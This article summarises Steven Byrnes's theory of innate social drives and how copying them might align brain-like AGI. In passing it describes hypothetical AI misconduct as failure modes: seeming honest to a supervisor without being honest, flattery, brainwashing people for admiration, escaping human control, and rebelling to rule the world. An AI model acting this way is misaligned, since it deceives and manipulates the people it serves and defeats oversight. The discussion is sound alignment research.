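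When the flag turns on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the model of feelings can take on whatever state fits the rest of the thought, which is about Zoe. If she seems miserable, the pattern for misery becomes active, and the assessor that predicts displeasure responds as it would to your own misery. The hardwired circuits receive this prediction while the flag is on, and the combination indicates that someone else seems unhappy. No gene has to specify where the cortex will store "Zoe" or "unemployment" for this to work.

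This assessor must not learn during that moment. You may be comfortable while you think about Zoe's misery, and an assessor that kept learning would soon stop associating such thoughts with displeasure. Byrnes therefore proposes that the assessor learns only while you are attending to your own body.

The brain also needs to keep Zoe's feelings separate from the feelings she causes in you. If she were a tyrannical boss, meeting her might be stressful for you and relaxing for her. Byrnes suggests that two assessors predict the same bodily reaction from different information. One uses what you see and learns that Zoe's arrival makes your heart race. The other uses the model of feelings, so it can register that Zoe is calm.

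Innate social reactions can therefore respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think. This is because the brainstem can use a signal for pain but not the information that Zoe is looking at a saxophone. Byrnes thinks this matches everyday experience, though that is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

### From another person's feelings to a reward

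Two further signals determine what your brain does with Zoe's unhappiness. One represents whether she is a friend or an enemy. The other is a brief jump in physiological arousal, which reflects how important the encounter feels. Byrnes describes a circuit instead of an equation, but a simplified version of it is

*r* = *f* × *a* × *p*,

where *p* is how pleased the other person seems, *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and *a* is arousal.

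Suppose Zoe is miserable, so *p* = −4. If she is a close friend, with *f* = 1 and *a* = 2, your reward is −8, and cheering her up until *p* = +1 would raise it to +2. If she is an enemy, with *f* = −1 and the same *a*, your reward is +8. If she is a stranger you barely notice, with *f* = 1 and *a* = 0.1, your reward is only −0.4.

The same circuit could also make people want to be liked, even though it can't detect what another person is thinking about. The flag turns on most strongly when someone looks you in the eye, turns to face you or calls out to you, and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. You therefore learn to want your friends to be pleased with you as well as happy. *Social drives 1* (2025) names the four resulting kinds of reward.

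| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick a fight |

People vary in how much they care about others' happiness and how much about being admired. Byrnes argues that one circuit can produce this variation, because the balance between the two depends on when the circuit is active. Someone who barely reacts to an overheard voice but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to seek admiration. He suggests that many autistic people have the opposite pattern, because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it.

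The evidence from animals is limited. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only one they feel friendly towards, and they will choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat. Byrnes points out that they may simply find a happy squeak rewarding, which would not require them to represent another rat's feelings. He calls his division of the brain "rock-solid" and feels fairly good about the mechanism for reading feelings, but considers the particular circuits much more speculative. He also grants that two, three or seven circuits could do what he attributes to one.

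### What the two rewards are for

Sympathy Reward should make an AGI want people to feel good. It would be dangerous by itself, because the surest way to make people feel good might be to strap them to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes thinks sympathy also gives people some motivation to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and that it contributed to the use of lobotomies.

Byrnes thinks most people would not drug a friend because of Approval Reward. A person who wants friends' approval comes to care about what those friends want, about keeping to shared norms, and about being the kind of person they would admire. An AGI with this reward might be honest because it took pride in honesty. Byrnes doesn't know of another way to get such motives. He also has not thought of a goal that an AGI could pursue ruthlessly that would help prevent human extinction without causing it.

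Both rewards depend on what the agent is thinking, unlike the behaviourist rewards that Byrnes criticises. In his example, if the brain punished only the sight of a spider, you could feel better by shutting your eyes, and you would gradually learn that unseen spiders are fine. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for seeing happy faces would have no reason to care about a friend who was suffering out of sight. In Byrnes's model, Thought Assessors let the belief that a spider is nearby, or that a friend is in pain, trigger the punishment.

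A thought alone can also trigger the reward of approval. If you realise that a puzzling remark someone made an hour ago was a compliment, you feel pleased, although nothing around you has changed. You can also get a little reward by imagining that someone you admire is watching. Byrnes suspects that a typical person does this as often as 10,000 times a day, and that this habit is what we call pride. The imagined observer can be Jesus or a cartoon character. This matters for safety because an agent that wants real people's approval could try to get it by brainwashing them, which is impossible with a cartoon character.

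### How sympathy and approval go wrong

A friend's misery is unpleasant, and you can stop the unpleasantness either by helping or by no longer perceiving a suffering friend. The simplest way to avoid perceiving one is to look away. People also decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter, fail to see a person there at all, or convince themselves that the sufferer is doing fine. In the formula, these responses change *f*, *a* or *p* without changing anything for Zoe. Byrnes's examples include indifference to the suffering of slaves.

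Making sympathy stronger would not necessarily stop an agent from avoiding thoughts of suffering. Byrnes compares suffering to litter in a park. You might pick up a single piece, but if someone had emptied a whole skip onto the grass, you would sit somewhere else. He finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to suffering. He suggests that they do so partly because anxiety holds their attention and partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate. Sympathy therefore relies on the desire for approval to keep people from looking away.

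A reward that depends on beliefs encourages self-deception, because a false belief can be rewarding. An AGI that could edit its own code might be able to ignore suffering more completely than any person can.

The opposite error is to care about things that merely resemble people. Innate detectors respond to faces and voices, so people can feel for teddy bears. Byrnes gives Blake Lemoine, who tried to help Google's language model LaMDA, as another example. An AGI with this fault might use resources on toys that could have helped humans. Byrnes would tune its detectors specifically to people and let it treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He says people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice, which would leave animals with little protection when it does.

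The desire for approval has its own faults, since it leads people to hog credit, hide mistakes, flatter the powerful and lie. Powerful people often surround themselves with flatterers because it feels good. A superintelligence that mainly wanted admiration might make everyone admire it, then alter their brains so that they could admire it more.

### Editing and installing the drives

Byrnes would leave out schadenfreude and provocation, most easily by fixing *f* at a positive value so that the AGI never regards anyone as an enemy. He isn't worried that it would then fail to stop bullies, since sympathy for their victims would be enough to motivate it. But an AGI that never felt spite might be unable to recognise spite in others, because under the proposed mechanism an agent recognises other people's feelings using what it has learned from its own. He suggests that designers might have to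 include such emotions at very low levels, perhaps only during training.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* breaks the installation of these drives into steps. The AGI first needs concepts of human emotions that its reward function can locate. Designers could give it human-like emotions and copy the brain's method, or let it watch many videos and then search its world model for the concepts and label them. Byrnes leans towards the second approach. A complete working model of human emotions and moods would help with either, but nobody has one.

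The AGI must also think about people's feelings when it encounters people. Engineers could use existing face and speech detection software as its innate detectors, and make paying attention to people rewarding. Finally, its thoughts about feelings must trigger the rewards. Videos could teach sympathy, but a desire for approval requires live conversation in which someone reacts to the AGI itself. Designers could program it to care about the approval of particular people.

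### What Byrnes concluded in July 2026

Byrnes posted these notes on 8 July 2026, after four months of trying to apply his theory to AGI. He assumes that one group has already built a ruthless brain-like AGI, that other groups will follow within a year or two, and that it is too late for a global pause. The AGI therefore has to behave well and, within months, help protect the world from someone else's ruthless superintelligence.

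He spends longest on whether good conduct would survive a huge imbalance of power. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would catch, so perhaps nothing would restrain it. But he also dislikes getting caught by people who wouldn't mind the lie, and he is hardly bothered when people think less of him for openly disagreeing with them. He concludes that what he really cares about is being honest, and that pride in being honest can survive such an imbalance, but only if it forms in the right way.

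Byrnes distinguishes two ways a person can come to take pride in something. Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs ("person-first"), or because he loves wine, comes to admire others who love it, and then enjoys being like them ("desire-first"). If an AGI learned honesty person-first from a supervisor called Hugh, it would be rewarded only when Hugh approved, but some of those times it would not have been honest. It would probably learn to seem honest to Hugh. The desire-first route would start from an innate dislike of being confused. Byrnes thinks this dislike, combined with Approval Reward, can grow into pride in finding out the truth and telling others, and that it did so in him.

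His favourite plan is therefore a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not change them. It would work out what to do about superintelligence and explain the options to people. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he considers the alternatives worse. An AGI that prevents rogue superintelligences by itself would almost certainly escape human control, and a helpful assistant might tell people what they wanted to hear.

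One likely failure is that the AGI, whatever its motives, may recommend something drastic and people may not believe it. An AGI persuasive enough to convince them would also be persuasive enough to lead them badly astray if its values were slightly wrong. The technical step is uncertain too, because Byrnes is still unsure how a love of understanding turns into pride in honesty. He once thought it depended on falsely assuming that other people share one's tastes, a mistake a clever AGI would soon correct. He now suspects it depends on some interaction between thoughts that would last, but he hasn't identified it. The main evidence that the route works is a handful of honest enthusiasts, including Byrnes himself.

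Byrnes is still undecided about whether designers should stop an AGI's desires from changing. He now leans towards letting them change, as they do in humans, and relying on the AGI's foresight to preserve what matters to it.

### Evidence from psychopathy

Psychopaths, whom Byrnes usually calls sociopaths, provide the best natural test of whether kindness depends on innate drives. Many grow up in ordinary families and know what others consider right but don't care about it, which suggests that knowledge and upbringing are not enough.

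Byrnes suggests that low physiological arousal is the root cause, at least in the type that popular culture calls a sociopath. In the formula, a person whose *a* is 0.1 instead of 2 gets a reward of −0.4 from a close friend's misery instead of −8. The reward from approval shrinks by the same factor, while hunger is unaffected because it doesn't pass through this circuit. This would explain why such people can be both callous and shameless. The psychologist Martha Stout regards appeals for pity as a telltale sign of a sociopath. Byrnes's explanation is that sociopaths use such appeals because they work, without the discomfort most people feel at looking pitiful.

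Some sociopaths nevertheless badly want to be powerful. Byrnes attributes this to a separate "drive to feel feared". He may be right, but this shows how easily the theory can be fitted to contrary evidence by adding a drive. Psychopaths also differ from other people in more than arousal, for example in how they respond to threats, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the circuit he proposes.

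*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that humans constantly simulate one another, and that doing what others would like often feels good in itself, even when they are strangers. An AI that became good at simulating people might then need little else to care about them. Manipulative psychopaths are a counterexample because they understand people without caring about them, so something besides simulation seems necessary.

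If weakening one signal is enough to turn a kind person into a callous one, engineers copying the human drives into an AI would also have to get the strength of that signal right.

### Do people get their morals from culture?

Moral views differ greatly between societies and centuries, and no gene explains those differences. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 abstract, criticizes AI researchers for trying to satisfy individual preferences without a well-founded theory of how human societies work. It argues that the basic alignment problem of every society is getting self-interested people to act for the good of others. On this view, copying one person's drives would leave out much of what makes people behave well.

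Byrnes agrees that experience matters, and points to the terrible effects of neglect on children in Romanian orphanages. But he rejects the suggestion that raising an AGI in a loving family would be enough. People have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and some of those attempts ended with someone losing a limb. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that children's tendency to become kind when treated kindly evolved, so kind parents would not make an AI kind if it lacked that tendency.

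Byrnes also doubts that a good childhood would have lasting effects. Children who move to a distant city often drop the habits their parents taught them and adopt ones that suit them better. An AGI that keeps learning would do the same in the real world, which its designers don't control. He acknowledges that early experience could matter more for an AGI than for a person if the AGI acted quickly and irreversibly, or locked in its early desires by editing its code.

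The two explanations may be compatible, since culture could determine which behaviour people admire even if the desire to be admired comes from an innate drive. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that, from early in human history, approval and disapproval helped to pass on norms by acting as reward and punishment. This is close to what Approval Reward would do.

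Even if an AGI had the human drive to imitate those it admires, it wouldn't be guaranteed to learn good values. Thirteen-year-olds tend to imitate seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. An AGI could likewise adopt the norms of whoever impressed it most, and in a world full of AGIs, that might be another AGI rather than a human.

Approval might also be too simple to explain morality. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes evidence for psychological machinery dedicated to norms, which learns local rules and makes people follow them and punish those who don't. If so, designers who copied only sympathy and approval would leave out part of what produces human morality. One of Byrnes's readers raised a version of this problem by asking how punishment could have started, since people can win approval by punishing a liar only if others already understand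 that punishing liars shows that one values honesty. Byrnes replied that anger comes first. If Alice wants pizza and her sister insists on sushi, Alice gets angry for reasons that have nothing to do with approval. Everyone learns that people get angry about what they dislike, so anger at a liar can then impress an honest friend. The reply is plausible, but Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how the initial anger turns a friend into an enemy.

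### Would the drives stay safe in a more capable agent?

Human drives evolved in creatures that needed one another and could seldom dominate everyone else. Byrnes worries that these drives have good effects only in such conditions. People with unchecked power often behave badly, and people deprived of company can become disoriented. In his debate with himself, the optimist answers that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is weak evidence, because he is a single example, lived among people, and had nothing like absolute power.

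Even if designers made the first social-instinct AGIs generous, competition might lead companies to replace them with more selfish versions that made more money.

Other researchers doubt that safe motives have to resemble human ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an AI's virtues only need to produce safe behaviour in situations where it could do serious harm. This is a more modest target than a mind that would make good decisions about everything. Carlsmith acknowledges that it leaves some problems unsolved, including an AI that pursues a long-term goal by any route its principles don't forbid. Byrnes has the same worry about an AGI with human drives, so neither approach has an advantage on this problem.

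A reader of the July notes proposed risk aversion instead, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. An AI that strongly preferred a small certain payment to a gamble on ruling the world would cooperate, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes doubted that this would help with the emergency he has in mind. Suppose rebelling gives the AI a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of catastrophe. If it gives honest advice instead and people follow it, the AI gets $500 and survives, but if they ignore it, catastrophe follows. The AI values ruling the world more than $500, so honesty can be the better choice only if people are more than 50% likely to listen. A strong liking for immediate payment wouldn't help, because the AI could also earn the $500 by giving advice that pleased people but didn't work. The reader answered that such an AI would choose a nearly certain reduction in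 risk over a less certain chance of eliminating it. That would make the AI safer if cooperation were nearly certain to reduce the risk, but Byrnes disputes that it is.

### Mapping the circuits

All of this depends on circuits that nobody has found. Byrnes guesses that the "thinking of a conspecific" flag is one of many small groups of cells in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, where the mouse circuit for loneliness is. He doesn't know where the friend-or-enemy signal is, but expects it to involve two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as with hunger and fullness. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another chapter of his series, reports good progress on the reverse-engineering project but much work remaining. The third version of the 2024 theory, a May 2026 preprint, still presents it as a "sketch".

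Several researchers want a larger effort. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues including Marblestone, reviews ways neuroscience could make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities its learning systems reduce. Marblestone has also argued for mapping the brain's wiring on a large scale. Such a map could show which hardwired circuits train which parts of the learning systems.

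Most brain maps published so far don't cover the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes considers the source of the learner's rewards. In 2024, the FlyWire project published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which in Byrnes's scheme is part of the learner. Atlases of mouse cell types do cover the hypothalamus and brainstem, but a list of cell types doesn't show what each one does. Byrnes thinks even a complete wiring diagram of a human brain would take an enormous amount of work to interpret.

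*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* explains that Byrnes's revised series makes reward function design a research priority alongside this work. He next plans to study how personalities differ, which needs no new brain data. His theory is that people vary mainly in the strength of the same innate drives. If he can work out which strengths produce someone who would rather be right than be liked, he will have a better idea of what settings to give an AGI. But personality surveys can't show whether the circuit exists. To check that, he suggests that experimenters find an innate detector for faces or voices, follow its connections, and test each group of neurons they reach. The flag should be among those groups, and it should also turn on when the animal merely expects company.
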